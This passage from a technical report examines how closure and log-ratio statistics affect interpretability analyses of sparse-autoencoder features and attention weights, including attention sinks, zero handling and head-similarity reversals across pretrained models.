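The geometric mean also gives every feature equal weight, even if the feature is weak or redundant. If an SAE represented S with eight identical features instead of one, the correlation between the centered log-ratios of a and b would rise from 0.74 to 0.95. If one weak feature in a set of ten dropped from 0.1 to 0.001, the centered values of the other nine would each rise by 0.46, as if those features had grown by 58%. These effects are small in large sets of independent and equally variable features, where the average correlation is −1/(D−1), as it is for shares.

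No transform of the shares can recover the raw correlation. The variance of the log-ratio is

var(log(a/b)) = var(log a) + var(log b) − 2 cov(log a, log b)

An analyst who has only shares knows the left side but none of the three terms on the right. Suppose a shared magnitude multiplies all three features on each token, and its logarithm has a variance of 0.37. The logarithms of a and b now correlate at 0.9 instead of 0, but every share and every log-ratio stays the same.

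### Log-ratio variances and proportionality

Analysts can avoid choosing a reference by computing the variance of every log-ratio. Aitchison put these variances in a matrix with entries τᵢⱼ = var(log(xᵢ/xⱼ)). In the example, the entry for a and b is 0.082, and the entries for a with S and b with S are both 1.248. In the soil samples from Northern Ireland, Greenacre and colleagues found the lowest variance, 0.0062, for samarium and ytterbium, and the highest, 5.06, for bromine and neodymium. The ratio of samarium to ytterbium typically varies by about 8%, and the ratio of bromine to neodymium by a factor of more than nine.

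The matrix also determines the covariance between any two log-ratios:

cov(log(xᵢ/xⱼ), log(xₖ/xₗ)) = (τᵢₗ + τⱼₖ − τᵢₖ − τⱼₗ)/2

Analysts can safely compare the correlation between two log-ratios with zero if the ratios have no feature in common. If four different features have independent raw activations, log(x₁/x₂) and log(x₃/x₄) are uncorrelated, regardless of the total or any magnitude the features share. But log(x₁/x₃) and log(x₂/x₃) correlate even when all three features are independent, because both contain x₃. A nonzero correlation between log-ratios of four different features does not show which of the four are related.

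If the log-ratio of two features has zero variance, their ratio never changes. *NetCoMi*, which describes software for bacterial networks, explains that proportional shares imply proportional absolute amounts. If the raw activations vary at all, they must then have a correlation of +1. This is the basis for proportionality, the measure that Lovell and colleagues proposed in place of correlation.

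Values above zero are harder to interpret, because the log-ratio variance has no natural scale. A value of 0.082 can come from two unrelated features that vary little, or from two closely related features that vary a lot. Lovell and colleagues therefore divide it by the variance of one feature's centered log-ratio. They call the result φ, but it is unrelated to the phi coefficient for co-activation. *Shrinkage improves estimation of microbial associations under different normalization methods* uses a symmetric version with a maximum of 1:

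ρ = 1 − var(log(xᵢ/xⱼ)) / (var(clr(x)ᵢ) + var(clr(x)ⱼ))

This scaling makes the result depend on the other features again. For a and b, Lovell's φ is 0.52 and ρ is +0.74 with S, but φ is 4 and ρ is −1 without it. A ρ of +0.74 would suggest that the two features are nearly proportional, even though they are independent. Erb and Notredame (2016) derive this problem in general in *How should we measure proportionality on relative gene expression data?* and call it spurious proportionality.

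Proportionality is also narrower than correlation. *Linear and nonlinear correlation estimators unveil undescribed taxa interactions in microbiome data* notes that when two quantities have a perfect straight-line relationship, φ is zero only if the line passes through the origin. For example, if one feature rises from 2 to 4 while another rises from 12 to 14, they are perfectly correlated, but the ratio of the second to the first falls from 6 to 3.5. This could easily happen with SAE features, since the encoder adds a constant to each one.

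Log-ratio variance alone also cannot show that features exclude each other. If a were always 4 when b was 6, and 6 when b was 4, the variance of log(a/b) would be 0.164, twice what it would be if a and b took those values independently. Two unrelated features whose logarithms had twice the variance would give the same result. To identify suppression, a researcher would need to know how much each feature varies by itself, which cannot be calculated from shares.

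### SparCC

The log-ratio variance matrix has D(D−1)/2 separate entries, while the log raw activations have D(D+1)/2 variances and covariances, which is D more. An analyst therefore needs D further pieces of information to estimate raw correlations from shares. In place of that information, SparCC, the log-ratio method that Friedman and Alm developed for bacterial data, assumes that most pairs are uncorrelated.

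Write wᵢ for the unknown variance of the logarithm of raw feature i. Adding up the log-ratio variances of feature i with all the others gives

Σ τᵢⱼ = (D−1)wᵢ + Σ wⱼ − 2 Σ cov(log xᵢ, log xⱼ), with all sums over j other than i.

If most pairs are uncorrelated, the last sum should be small, so SparCC sets it to zero. This leaves D equations for the D unknown variances. Solving them gives the covariance of each pair as (wᵢ + wⱼ − τᵢⱼ)/2.

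For a, b and S, the three sums are 1.330, 1.330 and 2.496. Solving for the variances gives the true values, 0.041, 0.041 and 1.207, so SparCC correctly estimates a correlation of zero between a and b. It succeeds because the features are independent. If the shared magnitude from the earlier example multiplied all three, the log-ratios would not change and SparCC would still return zero, but the true correlation of the logarithms would be 0.9. Zero is the better answer if the magnitude is a nuisance, but it is wrong if the analyst wants the correlation of the activations as the decoder uses them.

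Groups of related features also violate the assumption. For example, suppose ten features with equal variance form two groups of five, with a log correlation of 0.8 within each group and 0 between the groups. Solving the equations once gives 0.69 within the groups and −0.55 between them, so unrelated features appear negatively correlated. Friedman and Alm reduce this error by leaving the most strongly correlated pair out of the sums, solving again and repeating. If this removed every pair within the groups, the estimates would be exact. *Limitations of Correlation-Based Inference in Complex Virus-Microbe Communities* describes SparCC as robust to violations of its assumption, but this may not hold for SAE features, which can form many overlapping groups.

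A researcher who has the raw activations needs neither SparCC nor its assumption.

### The dispute over strict coherence

Statisticians disagree about whether an analysis has to be exactly coherent. In their 2022 reappraisal of Aitchison's work, Greenacre and colleagues argue that being close to coherent is enough, which they call quasi-coherence. Greenacre's earlier *Measuring Subcompositional Incoherence* proposed measuring how far a method departs from coherence instead of simply rejecting the method. The looser standard allows power transforms such as (x^λ − 1)/λ, which approach the logarithm as λ approaches zero but can still be applied to shares of zero.

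The reappraisal also argues that isometric coordinates are unnecessarily complicated. In the soil data, additive log-ratios with aluminium as the reference reproduced the arrangement of the 6,799 samples, with a correlation of 0.990 between the two sets of positions. Aluminium's share is very stable, so the log-ratio of an element to aluminium is close to the logarithm of the element's own share.

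A feature with a stable share is a good reference for describing samples, but not necessarily for recovering raw correlations. In the example, S has the most stable share on a logarithmic scale, with a variance of 0.09 compared with 0.68 for a and for b. Yet its raw activation varies ninefold, and using S as the reference produces the spurious correlation of +0.97. A reference with a constant raw activation would give the correct value of zero, because dividing by a constant does not affect correlations. But we cannot tell from the shares alone which feature, if any, has a constant raw activation.

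In *The statistical analysis of complete compositional data*, Greenacre and Erb (2026) argue that coherence is irrelevant when a composition is complete, meaning that no parts could be added to it. Their main example is how 980 people in the United Kingdom divided a day among 14 activities. Time spent on work and on leisure had a rank correlation of −0.59. Greenacre and Erb see such negative correlations as real trade-offs, since a day has only 24 hours.

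They also compared predictions from shares and from log-ratios. For self-rated health among the 652 people under 60, log-ratios gave a slightly better fit. For the habitat of 74 fish, predicted from their stomach contents, shares gave the better fit, though each method misclassified five fish. These results do not favour either scale in general.

The argument about completeness is convincing about what a negative correlation means. It does not make the correlation evidence of a particular relation, because people who divided their day at random would also show negative correlations. Few feature sets are complete in this sense. A larger SAE dictionary can add features, and a hand-picked set of ten leaves others out. An attention head's weights come closer to being complete, since they cover every token the head can attend to and the model fixes their total, but each new token adds another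 part.

In *40 years after Aitchison's article "The statistical analysis of compositional data"*, Coenders, Egozcue and colleagues (2023) defend the stricter view that coherence is essential. They object that power transforms conflict with the field's basic principles and the geometry of the simplex. Their argument restates these principles more than it answers the evidence that approximate methods work well. Egozcue and Pawlowsky-Glahn offer a more constructive reply in *Subcompositional coherence and a novel proportionality index of parts*. They attribute spurious correlation to incoherence and propose a new index of proportionality based on a coherent system of functions.

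For softmax, the way the model works supports the strict view. Papamichalis and Ruane prove that only one distance between two sets of weights, up to a constant factor, meets five conditions, and that it is the ordinary distance between their centered log-ratios. Two of the conditions are that adding the same biases to both sets of scores doesn't change the distance and that the distance scales with temperature. Both describe operations that a model can perform on its scores. Yamada and colleagues likewise say that this geometry is "not a modeling choice".

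That claim is too strong, because the proof also requires the parallelogram law, a property of ordinary straight-line distance. Without that law, other distances qualify, such as the sum of the absolute differences between centered log-ratios. The argument from softmax also does not apply to SAE activations, which the decoder adds up without exponentiating or dividing them.

The two schools' methods are likely to agree in practice if dropping the most variable features and renormalizing the rest hardly changes the result. For a and b, doing this reverses the result, so the correlation of shares fails even the looser standard.

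## Zeros and missing totals

The log-ratio of two SAE features is defined only on tokens where both are active, because log-ratios require positive values. If an SAE with 16,384 features activates 32 on each token, 99.8% of its values are zero. Two independent features that each fire on 1% of tokens are both active on about one token in 10,000.

Biologists who use log-ratios have a milder version of this problem. According to Yamada and colleagues, zeros often make up 70% or more of the entries in data on bacteria and cell types. Statisticians have developed several remedies, and the right one depends on why a value is zero.

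### Kinds of zeros

*A field guide for the compositional analysis of any-omics data* distinguishes three kinds of zeros. A rounded zero is a positive value too small for the instrument to detect. A count zero occurs when something is present but the sample is too small to include it. An essential zero is a true zero, such as a non-smoker's spending on tobacco. Analysts often replace rounded and count zeros with small positive numbers, but an essential zero has no underlying positive value to estimate.

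Count zeros can arise when an analyst counts how often a feature fires in a short document. The zeros in the activations themselves come from the SAE's activation rule:

| Rule | Sets a value to zero if | Can the zero hide a positive value? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | It is negative | No |
| JumpReLU | It is below the feature's threshold | Yes, up to the threshold |
| TopK | It is not among the k largest | Yes, up to the k-th largest value on that token |

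Under JumpReLU and TopK, some zeros are therefore rounded zeros. The TopK limit changes from token to token because it depends on the other features. The detection limit also varies in bacterial data. *A zero-inflated beta mixture model for marginal mediation analysis* treats a bacterium as undetected if its share multiplied by the number of DNA sequences read is below one, so the limit is a share of 0.1% with 1,000 sequences and 0.001% with 100,000.

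A zero means that the decoder adds nothing for that feature, but the concept may still be in the text, as in the earlier example of the absorbed feature for words starting with S.

Neither of the standard treatments fits these zeros well. Replacement assumes a hidden value between zero and the detection limit, but many SAE values are negative before the activation rule, and negative numbers have no real logarithm. For essential zeros, *Modelling compositional data with structural zero values* (Alzeley and Tsagris, 2026) models which parts are zero separately from the sizes of the rest. This approach assumes that zeros don't come from a threshold on an underlying value, but SAE zeros do. *Testing for a common subspace in compositional datasets with structural zeros* (2025) instead groups observations that have the same parts missing. With 32 of 16,384 features active, nearly every token could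 form its own group.

Interpretability researchers have an advantage because they can record each feature's value before applying the activation rule and see how far below the limit it was.

### Replacing zeros with a small number

Suppose a feature is active on 1% of tokens, always at 0.1, and an analyst replaces its zeros with a constant δ. The variance of its logarithm is then

0.01 × 0.99 × (log 0.1 − log δ)².

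| Replacement δ | Variance of the logarithm |
|---|---|
| 0.0325 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.21 |
| 0.000001 | 1.31 |
| 0.0000000001 | 4.25 |

The activations are the same in every row, so any difference in the results comes from the constant. The first constant follows a common recommendation to use 65% of the detection limit, which here is a JumpReLU feature's threshold of 0.05. The last is the one Yamada and colleagues added to proportions of cell types. They added 1 to bacterial counts, and they note that there is no consensus on the best choice.

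Replacing zeros also makes the logarithm almost an on/off indicator. If the logarithm of a feature's strength has a standard deviation of 0.5 when the feature is active, that variation adds only 0.0025 to the variance, about 1% of the 0.21 in the second row. The correlation between the logarithms of two such features will therefore be close to their phi coefficient, which an analyst can compute without choosing a constant.

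The centered log-ratio also loses its main advantage, scale invariance. With 32 active features out of 16,384, the geometric mean is almost equal to δ, so dividing by it removes almost none of the differences in overall magnitude. If every active feature doubles, their centered values all rise by about 0.69. Replacing zeros after computing shares fixes this but makes the result incoherent, because dropping some features changes the remaining shares but not δ.

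A more careful method is multiplicative replacement, which Tang, Nordhausen and colleagues (2026) review in *A critical comparison of handling zeros in high-dimensional compositional count data*. It sets each zero share to δ and multiplies the other shares by a common factor so the total stays one. This preserves the ratios between the nonzero shares. But if an SAE has 16,352 zeros on a token, a δ of 0.001 would make the replacements add up to 16.4, leaving the active features with a combined share of −15.4. δ has to be below about 0.00006 to keep their shares positive.

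Tang and colleagues saw the same failure in some samples when they tested 11 methods for replacing zeros. Their data, counts of 3,937 microbial genes from 89 rabbits, had no zeros, so they could set small values to zero and compare each method's replacements with the true values. With few zeros, multiplicative replacement preserved the distances between samples fairly well but created artificial correlations. A method that estimates the missing values from the main patterns in the data was more stable.

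In the most extreme test, only 80% of the values in every second gene were zero. *Accounting statement analysis at industry level* (2023) advises that analysts should ideally replace zeros only when they make up less than 20% of a part. An SAE feature that is zero on 99% of tokens is far outside the range where these methods have support.

### Separating presence from strength

Economists face a similar problem with earnings, which are zero for people without work. They often use log(1 + Y), which is defined at zero. *Logs with zeros?* (Chen and Roth, 2022) proves that if a treatment changes how many people have an outcome of zero, its average effect on log(1 + Y) can take any size, depending on the units of Y. Chen and Roth also recalculated results from published papers that used a similar transformation. In half of these papers, multiplying the outcome by 100 changed the estimated effect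 by more than its original size.

SAE activations have no natural unit either, because researchers often rescale the model's vectors before training. Suppose a feature always has an activation of 1 when it fires, and an intervention raises its firing rate from 1% to 3% of tokens. The average of log(1 + activation) rises by 0.014. In units a hundred times smaller, the same activation is 100, and the average rises by 0.092.

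One solution Chen and Roth discuss is to estimate two effects, one on whether the outcome is positive and one on its size when it is. The second effect is hard to estimate in economics because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment. But interpretability researchers can run the same text through a model with and without an intervention. They can then report how many tokens gained or lost the feature, and the average percentage change on tokens where it was active both times.

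The same separation works for relations between features. An analyst can use phi or lift to measure whether two features fire together, then correlate their strengths on tokens where both are active. Selecting only those tokens can bias the correlation, even when the analyst uses raw activations.

When each feature has its own threshold, keeping only the tokens where both features are active leaves unrelated features unrelated but makes real relations look weaker. For example, suppose the values of two features before the activation rule are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, and each feature is active when its value is above average. On tokens where both are active, the correlation is 0.27. The drop is larger for features that are active less often.

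TopK can create a correlation between unrelated features. For example, if three independent features have values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and TopK keeps the two largest, the first two are both active only when both exceed the third. The higher the third value, the higher both must be, so their strengths have a correlation of +0.16 on tokens where both are active. Their on/off values have a correlation of −0.5 over all tokens. Using the values from before TopK is applied, and including all tokens, avoids both effects. These figures are calculated from the assumed distributions, not measured on a trained SAE.

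### Transforms and groups that allow zeros

The power transforms from the previous section accept zeros, but the analyst has to choose the power λ. For the feature that is active on 1% of tokens at 0.1, the variance after the transform is 0.004 with λ = 0.5 and 0.62 with λ = 0.1. The result therefore depends on the choice of λ, as it did on the choice of δ. Tang and colleagues explain that analysts usually choose λ from the data, for example by how well the transformed data predict an outcome. A study of correlations may have no outcome to predict.

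Taking square roots of the shares requires no further choice, and the squares of the results conveniently sum to one. But the results still depend on the total. In this report's first example, a feature's share fell from 0.20 to 0.10 because another feature grew, so the square root of its share fell from 0.45 to 0.32.

Correspondence analysis, a method for mapping tables of counts or shares, also works with zeros. When it compares two tokens, it divides each squared difference in share by the feature's average share, which gives rare features a lot of weight. Suppose two features both have a share of 0.1 when active, but one is active on 1% of tokens and the other on 50%. The rare feature adds 0.01/0.001 = 10 to the squared distance between a token that has it and one that doesn't, while the common feature adds only 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. The extra weight on rare features may help an analyst find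 unusual tokens, but it doesn't remove the effects of closure.

Merging features reduces the number of zeros, because a group is zero only when all its members are. But the groups have to be large. If each feature fires independently on 1% of tokens, a group of 100 is zero on 37% of tokens, and a group of 500 on 0.7%. Park, Park and Ahn (2025), in *Geometry-preserving and interpretable dimension reduction of compositional data*, propose a form of merging that can divide one part among several groups. They used it to reduce 23 types of bacteria to three groups, which moderately separated samples from five body sites.

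Merging features into groups is useful for describing broad topics, but it hides relations within each group. If the analyst uses the groups' shares, merging also strengthens the closure effect, because fewer parts divide the total. Adding up raw activations within each group avoids this stronger closure effect.

### What a missing total costs

Biologists accept these difficulties because they often have only shares to work with. A sequencing machine reads an arbitrary number of DNA sequences from a sample, so biologists cannot tell from the number of sequences how many bacteria the sample contained. *Scale Reliant Inference* (Nixon, Letourneau and colleagues, 2022) formally defines an inference as scale-reliant if its answer depends on a total that the data do not determine.

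The covariance between the logarithms of two raw amounts is scale-reliant, while the average log-ratio of two parts is not. Nixon and colleagues prove that no estimator of a scale-reliant quantity is unbiased or reliably approaches the true value as the data grow. With more data, standard methods can report less uncertainty about a wrong answer.

For changes between two conditions, the missing information is a single number. Gu, Chiaromonte and Silverman (2025), in *Sparse Bayesian Partially Identified Models for Sequence Count Data*, write the change in a part's log amount as the change in its log share plus the change in the log total, which is the same for every part. Any normalization has to supply a value for this common shift. The table applies this to the first example of this report, where raw activations of (2, 3, 5) on token A became (2, 3, 15) on token C:

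| Scale | Change in log of features 1, 2 and 3 | Correct for raw activations if |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0, 0, +1.10 | Always |
| Shares | −0.69, −0.69, +0.41 | The total is constant |
| Centered log-ratios | −0.37, −0.37, +0.73 | The geometric mean is constant |
| Log-ratios to feature 1 | 0, 0, +1.10 | Feature 1 is constant |

The last row is correct only because feature 1 happened not to change. *Explicit Scale Simulation for analysis of RNA-sequencing count data with ALDEx2* lists the same assumptions behind common normalizations in genetics and warns that when those assumptions are badly wrong, "all tools fail without warning".

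Gu and colleagues choose the shift that puts the most common change at zero, assuming that unchanged parts form the largest cluster. This works in the example, where two of the three features did not change. It would fail in a case that Quinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) simulate in *DeepCoDA*, where a mutation greatly increases a cell's production of 90% of its gene transcripts and leaves the other 10% the same. If the 90% rise by similar factors, the method would put their change at zero, and the other 10% would appear to fall.

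Predicting the total from the shares has not worked well either. In *Uncertainty Modeling Outperforms Machine Learning for Microbiome Data Analysis*, Konnaris, Saxena and colleagues (2025) collected 35 studies that had also measured the total amount of bacteria. They tested published models that predict this total, and on more than half of the outside datasets the models did worse than guessing the average.

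They then compared ways of finding which bacteria differ between two groups. With several widely used normalization methods, typically less than a quarter of the reported differences were real. Assuming equal totals cannot be the only reason, because another program made the same assumption and about 74% of the differences it reported on one type of data were real. Konnaris and colleagues got the best results by treating the total as uncertain. They assumed a 95% probability that the ratio of the two groups' totals was between 0.26 and 3.89.

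*Not every gene is special* (Dos Santos, Murariu and colleagues, 2026) tested allowing for uncertainty in the totals on 11 datasets with known artificial differences. This reduced false discoveries, but a difference had to be larger for the method to detect it. No tool combined few false discoveries with high sensitivity. Justin Silverman is an author of all these studies of uncertain totals, so tests by other groups would be valuable.

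### Keeping the total

Interpretability researchers can usually avoid this trade-off by storing the raw activations, from which they can compute any share or log-ratio later. If they store shares instead to save space, they can still recover the raw values by also storing each token's total.

Raw activations can still correlate because some tokens have larger vectors. An analyst can adjust for this by computing partial correlations, which means linearly regressing each feature on the total and correlating the residuals. The total should exclude the two features being compared. Otherwise the adjustment brings back the closure effect, and ten independent, equally variable features would have partial correlations of −0.11, the same as the correlations between their shares.

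The next table compares this with the transforms in two earlier examples. In the first, a, b and the dominant feature S are independent. In the second, ten features have independent levels but share a magnitude that varies from token to token. An analyst who wants to ignore that magnitude should get a correlation of zero in both:

| Method | a and b, with S | Two of ten features with a shared magnitude |
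|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0 | +0.44 |
| Shares | +0.88 | −0.11 |
| Centered log-ratios | +0.74 | −0.11 |
| Raw activations, adjusted for the total of the other features | 0 | +0.10 |

Only the last method gives a result close to zero in both cases. It leaves +0.10 in the second because eight other features give an imperfect measure of the shared magnitude. With 100 others, this falls to +0.01. Shares perform just as well in the second case, so the covariate has the advantage when one feature dominates the total. It also handles zeros without an added constant.

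Adjusting for the total can hide part of a genuine relation. This happens when a feature belongs to a large group that fires together, because the group raises the total. Reporting the correlation with and without the covariate shows how much the result depends on the adjustment. The length of the model's vector is another possible covariate. It is the better one if the SAE rescales its inputs, because the total of the SAE's activations then no longer reflects the vector's original length.

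### When the total has no meaning

Recording the total doesn't help with softmax, because the total depends on the common level of the scores, which does not affect the weights. For example, adding 5 to each of the scores 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1 multiplies the sum of their exponentials by about 148 but leaves the weights unchanged.

Statistical models with the same form have the same ambiguity. *The continuous categorical* (Gordon-Rodriguez, Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham, 2020) introduces a distribution for shares that allows zeros, and fixes one of the distribution's softmax parameters at zero so that the data can determine the others. SAE activations don't have this ambiguity, because their overall size affects the decoder's output.

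## Attention weights measured as proportions

Analysts of attention weights have no raw activations to go back to, but they must decide which tokens to include. Those comparing heads either keep the attention sink, the token that receives much of a head's weight, or drop it and renormalize the rest, and they rarely report which. Papamichalis and Ruane measured the effect of this choice in ten pretrained models. Their study is the most direct evidence that closure can change interpretability results, although it concerns similarity and entropy rather than correlations between features.

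### How large attention sinks are

In the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a token counts as a sink only if it receives a high weight and carries little information, as the marker at the start of a text does. A head has to distribute its full weight among tokens even when nothing in the text is useful to it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token has an unusually short value vector, which the head multiplies by the weight and adds to its output. A large weight on this token therefore changes the output less than its size suggests. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks are useful because they keep a model from mixing information between tokens too much.

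Estimates of the sink's size vary. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7% of the weight on average and 83% in one layer. Ruscio and colleagues give 30–40% for models such as Llama 3.1, while Papamichalis and Ruane cite about 80% for its largest version, which has 405 billion parameters. In one head of Llama-3.2-1B, Lee found that the first token's centered log-ratio averaged 6.1, so its weight was typically about 450 times the geometric mean.

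Some of this variation comes from closure. The share of 0.84 given earlier for Llama-3.2-1B is a share of the weight on the first 64 tokens only, because Papamichalis and Ruane renormalized over those tokens. Those tokens held 60–71% of all the weight in that model, so the sink's share of all the weight cannot average more than about 0.71.

Some recent designs reduce the attention sink. Gated attention multiplies a head's output by values computed from the input, so the head can contribute almost nothing without needing a sink. Rizwan and colleagues report that gating reduced the sink's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, though it had no such effect in their own models of about a million parameters. Other models add a learned sink parameter, which belongs to no token, to the softmax total. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), the first token in DeepSeek-V4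 can receive substantial weight despite this parameter. The weights on the text's tokens in such a model sum to less than one, and renormalizing them removes the learned sink but keeps any sink at the first token.

### A comparison of three heads

Papamichalis and Ruane illustrate the problem with three heads that distribute their weight over a sink and two other tokens, A and B:

| Head | Sink | A | B | A and B after dropping the sink |
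|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| q | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| r | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20, 0.80 |

Heads p and q each give A four times as much weight as B. Head r has the same sink weight as p but gives B more weight than A. An analyst wants to know whether q or r is more similar to p.

Three common measures are cosine similarity, Euclidean (straight-line) distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence. The last is based on entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is high when a head spreads its weight evenly and low when it concentrates the weight on a few tokens. To get the divergence between two heads, the analyst averages their weights, computes the entropy of the result and subtracts the average of the two heads' own entropies. The table adds the log-ratio distance, the ordinary distance between centered log-ratios:

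| Measure | p–q, sink kept | p–r, sink kept | p–q, sink dropped | p–r, sink dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.969 | 0.996 | 1 | 0.471 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0 | 0.193 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.259 | 0.085 | 0 | 0.849 |
| Log-ratio distance | 1.102 | 1.961 | 0 | 1.961 |

All three common measures rank r as closer to p when the sink is kept, but q as closer when it is dropped. A large sink leaves little weight for the other tokens, so differences in how heads weight those tokens have little effect on the measures. If two heads have the same sink weight s, their Jensen–Shannon divergence is exactly (1 − s) times what it would be without the sink. Here 1 − s is 0.1, so keeping the sink reduces the divergence from 0.193 to 0.019.

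Both rankings are correct, but the one that includes the sink compares how the heads distribute all their weight, while the other compares how they divide only the weight that doesn't go to the sink.

The log-ratio distance ranks q as closer with or without the sink. But if p and r both had a sink weight above about 0.963, with their relative weights on A and B unchanged, the log-ratio distance with the sink kept would also rank r as closer.

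### Separating the sink from the content

Papamichalis and Ruane call the tokens other than the sink the content. They show that the squared log-ratio distance between two heads is the sum of a content part and a sink part:

d² = d_content² + (b₁ − b₂)²

Here d_content is the log-ratio distance after dropping the sink. The sink balance b compares the sink's weight with the geometric mean g of the other weights. For D tokens,

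b = √((D−1)/D) · log(s/g).

For p, the geometric mean of 0.08 and 0.02 is 0.04, so b = √(2/3) · log(0.90/0.04) = 2.54. For q, b = 1.44. The distance of 1.10 between p and q is the difference between these balances and comes entirely from the sink. The distance of 1.96 between p and r comes entirely from the content.

Entropy has a similar split:

H = H_sink + (1 − s) · H_content, where H_sink = −s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s).

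The content entropy contributes to the total entropy in proportion to the weight that is not on the sink. If the sink has a weight of 0.84, raising the content entropy by 1 raises the total by only 0.16. Once the sink has at least half of the weight, any further increase in its weight lowers the total entropy, even if the head divides the rest in the same proportions as before.

Removing the sink can therefore reverse which of two heads looks more selective. With the sink's weight listed first, a head with weights of 0.95, 0.025 and 0.025 has an entropy of 0.23, so it looks more selective than a head with weights of 0.50, 0.4995 and 0.0005, which has an entropy of 0.70. Removing the sink and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 leaves the first head evenly divided between two tokens, with the highest possible entropy, 0.69. The second head then has nearly all its weight on one token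 and an entropy of 0.008.

Papamichalis and Ruane recommend reporting the sink's weight and the content entropy separately. This requires no log-ratios, because the split is a standard property of Shannon entropy.

### Reversals in ten pretrained models

The study covered nine language models, with 70 million to 3 billion parameters, and the image model ViT-B/16. The language models processed 2,000 Wikipedia passages, and the image model processed 2,048 photographs. Papamichalis and Ruane summarized each head by the geometric mean of its weights over many positions and inputs, renormalized to sum to one. For every model, they then drew 50,000 random sets of three heads and checked which of two heads was closer to the third, with and without the sink.

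| Model | Average sink weight | Sink weight in the head summaries | Reversed, Jensen–Shannon | Reversed, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 17.3% | 23.2% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.08 | 0.43 | 30.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-2 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 35.0% | 38.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.64 | 0.80 | 40.4% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.82 | 42.5% | 44.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.86 | 0.95 | 43.7% | 46.7% |
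| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.84 | 0.94 | 44.1% | 47.2% |

Across the ten models and three common measures, 17–47% of the verdicts reversed when the sink was removed. Two unrelated rankings would disagree half the time, so on the Llama models the verdict with the sink barely helps predict the verdict without it. The reversal rates were close to simulated curves that Papamichalis and Ruane had computed before running any model, with an average error of 4.8 percentage points.

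The geometric mean exaggerates the sink, most clearly in Pythia-70M, where it raises the sink's weight from 0.08 to 0.43. With ordinary averages, the Jensen–Shannon rate for Llama-3.2-1B falls from 44% to 37%, and the range for all models is 18–45%. The effect therefore does not depend on the geometric mean. However, the rates count all reversals equally, although a reversal matters little if the two heads were almost equally close to the third.

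The study gives a reversal rate of zero for the content part of the log-ratio distance. The rate is zero by definition, because that part ignores the sink under both conventions. Jensen–Shannon divergence would also have a reversal rate of zero if the analyst always dropped the sink first. The reversals are good evidence that analysts need to report which convention they used, but they do not show that log-ratios are better than other measures.

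### Head clusters in BERT

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between all pairs of attention heads in the language model BERT. They plotted the heads so that similar ones lie close together, and found that heads in the same layer were often neighbours.

Papamichalis and Ruane repeated the comparison on 512 passages of 128 tokens and sorted BERT's 144 heads into clusters. BERT has two sinks, a marker at the start of the text and a separator at the end. The separator received most of the weight in 68 heads, and the start marker in 12. When they kept the sinks, one cluster matched the 68 separator heads with a Jaccard similarity of 0.87–0.92, depending on the number of clusters. When they dropped both sinks, the best match was 0.46–0.49. The clusters found with and without the sinks agreed no better than chance.

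A single cluster of all 144 heads would have a Jaccard similarity of 68/144 = 0.47 with the separator heads, so the values after dropping the sinks are what we would expect if most heads had ended up in one big cluster. If so, the two sets of clusters disagree because this method finds no clear groups in the content, not because it finds different ones.

Papamichalis and Ruane call the most prominent structure in this analysis an artifact of the convention. That is too strong as a claim about where heads put their weight, since 68 heads put most of it on the separator. But it is a fair warning against reading the clusters as groups of heads that process words in similar ways.

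Papamichalis and Ruane also departed from the original analysis by averaging each head's weights before forming clusters. Clark and colleagues had added up the divergences token by token and drawn a map. Averaging hides which words a head attends to in a particular sentence, so Papamichalis and Ruane's result applies to clusters of average weights. The original map might be less sensitive to the sinks.

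### Entropy during training

Very low attention entropy has been linked to unstable training, so some researchers monitor it for a collapse. Papamichalis and Ruane followed the entropy of five Pythia models, a family whose developers published intermediate versions, from the first version they examined to the point where entropy was lowest:

| Model | Fall in total entropy | Part not due to a fall in content entropy |
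|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.78 | 30% |
| Pythia-160M | 1.55 | 53% |
| Pythia-410M | 2.11 | 70% |
| Pythia-1B | 1.58 | 95% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.01 | 79% |

In Pythia-1B, total entropy fell by 1.58 while content entropy fell by only 0.07. Someone monitoring the total would see a collapse, although the heads still spread their weight over the content almost as evenly as before. In the smallest model, however, the fall in content entropy accounts for most of the drop in the total.

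These percentages probably understate the sink's role because the calculation subtracts the full fall in content entropy, while total entropy includes content entropy weighted by 1 − s.

This analysis was exploratory and followed a failed prediction. Before the runs, Papamichalis and Ruane predicted that total entropy would fall while the log-ratio dispersion of the content (its log-ratio distance from equal weights) stayed roughly constant. Instead, the dispersion changed by 57%, 72% and 85% in the three smallest models and by 42% in the largest. The prediction approximately held only in Pythia-1B, where the dispersion changed by 16%.

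Log-ratio dispersion and content entropy can give different results because tokens with almost no weight strongly affect log-ratios. Suppose three content tokens have weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and the last falls to 0.0001 while the other two share the difference. The dispersion more than doubles, from 3.2 to 7.0, but the entropy falls only from 0.74 to 0.69. Content entropy is the better choice for monitoring how widely attention is spread. The evidence on how much the sink contributes still comes from a single family of models.

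### Pruning heads

Pruning provides a test with practical consequences. If two heads do nearly the same thing, removing one of them should do little harm. Papamichalis and Ruane ranked heads by the distance to their most similar head and removed the 20% with the smallest distances. They then measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better:

| Model | Before pruning | Jensen–Shannon, sink kept | Jensen–Shannon, sink dropped | Log-ratio, sink dropped | Two random choices |
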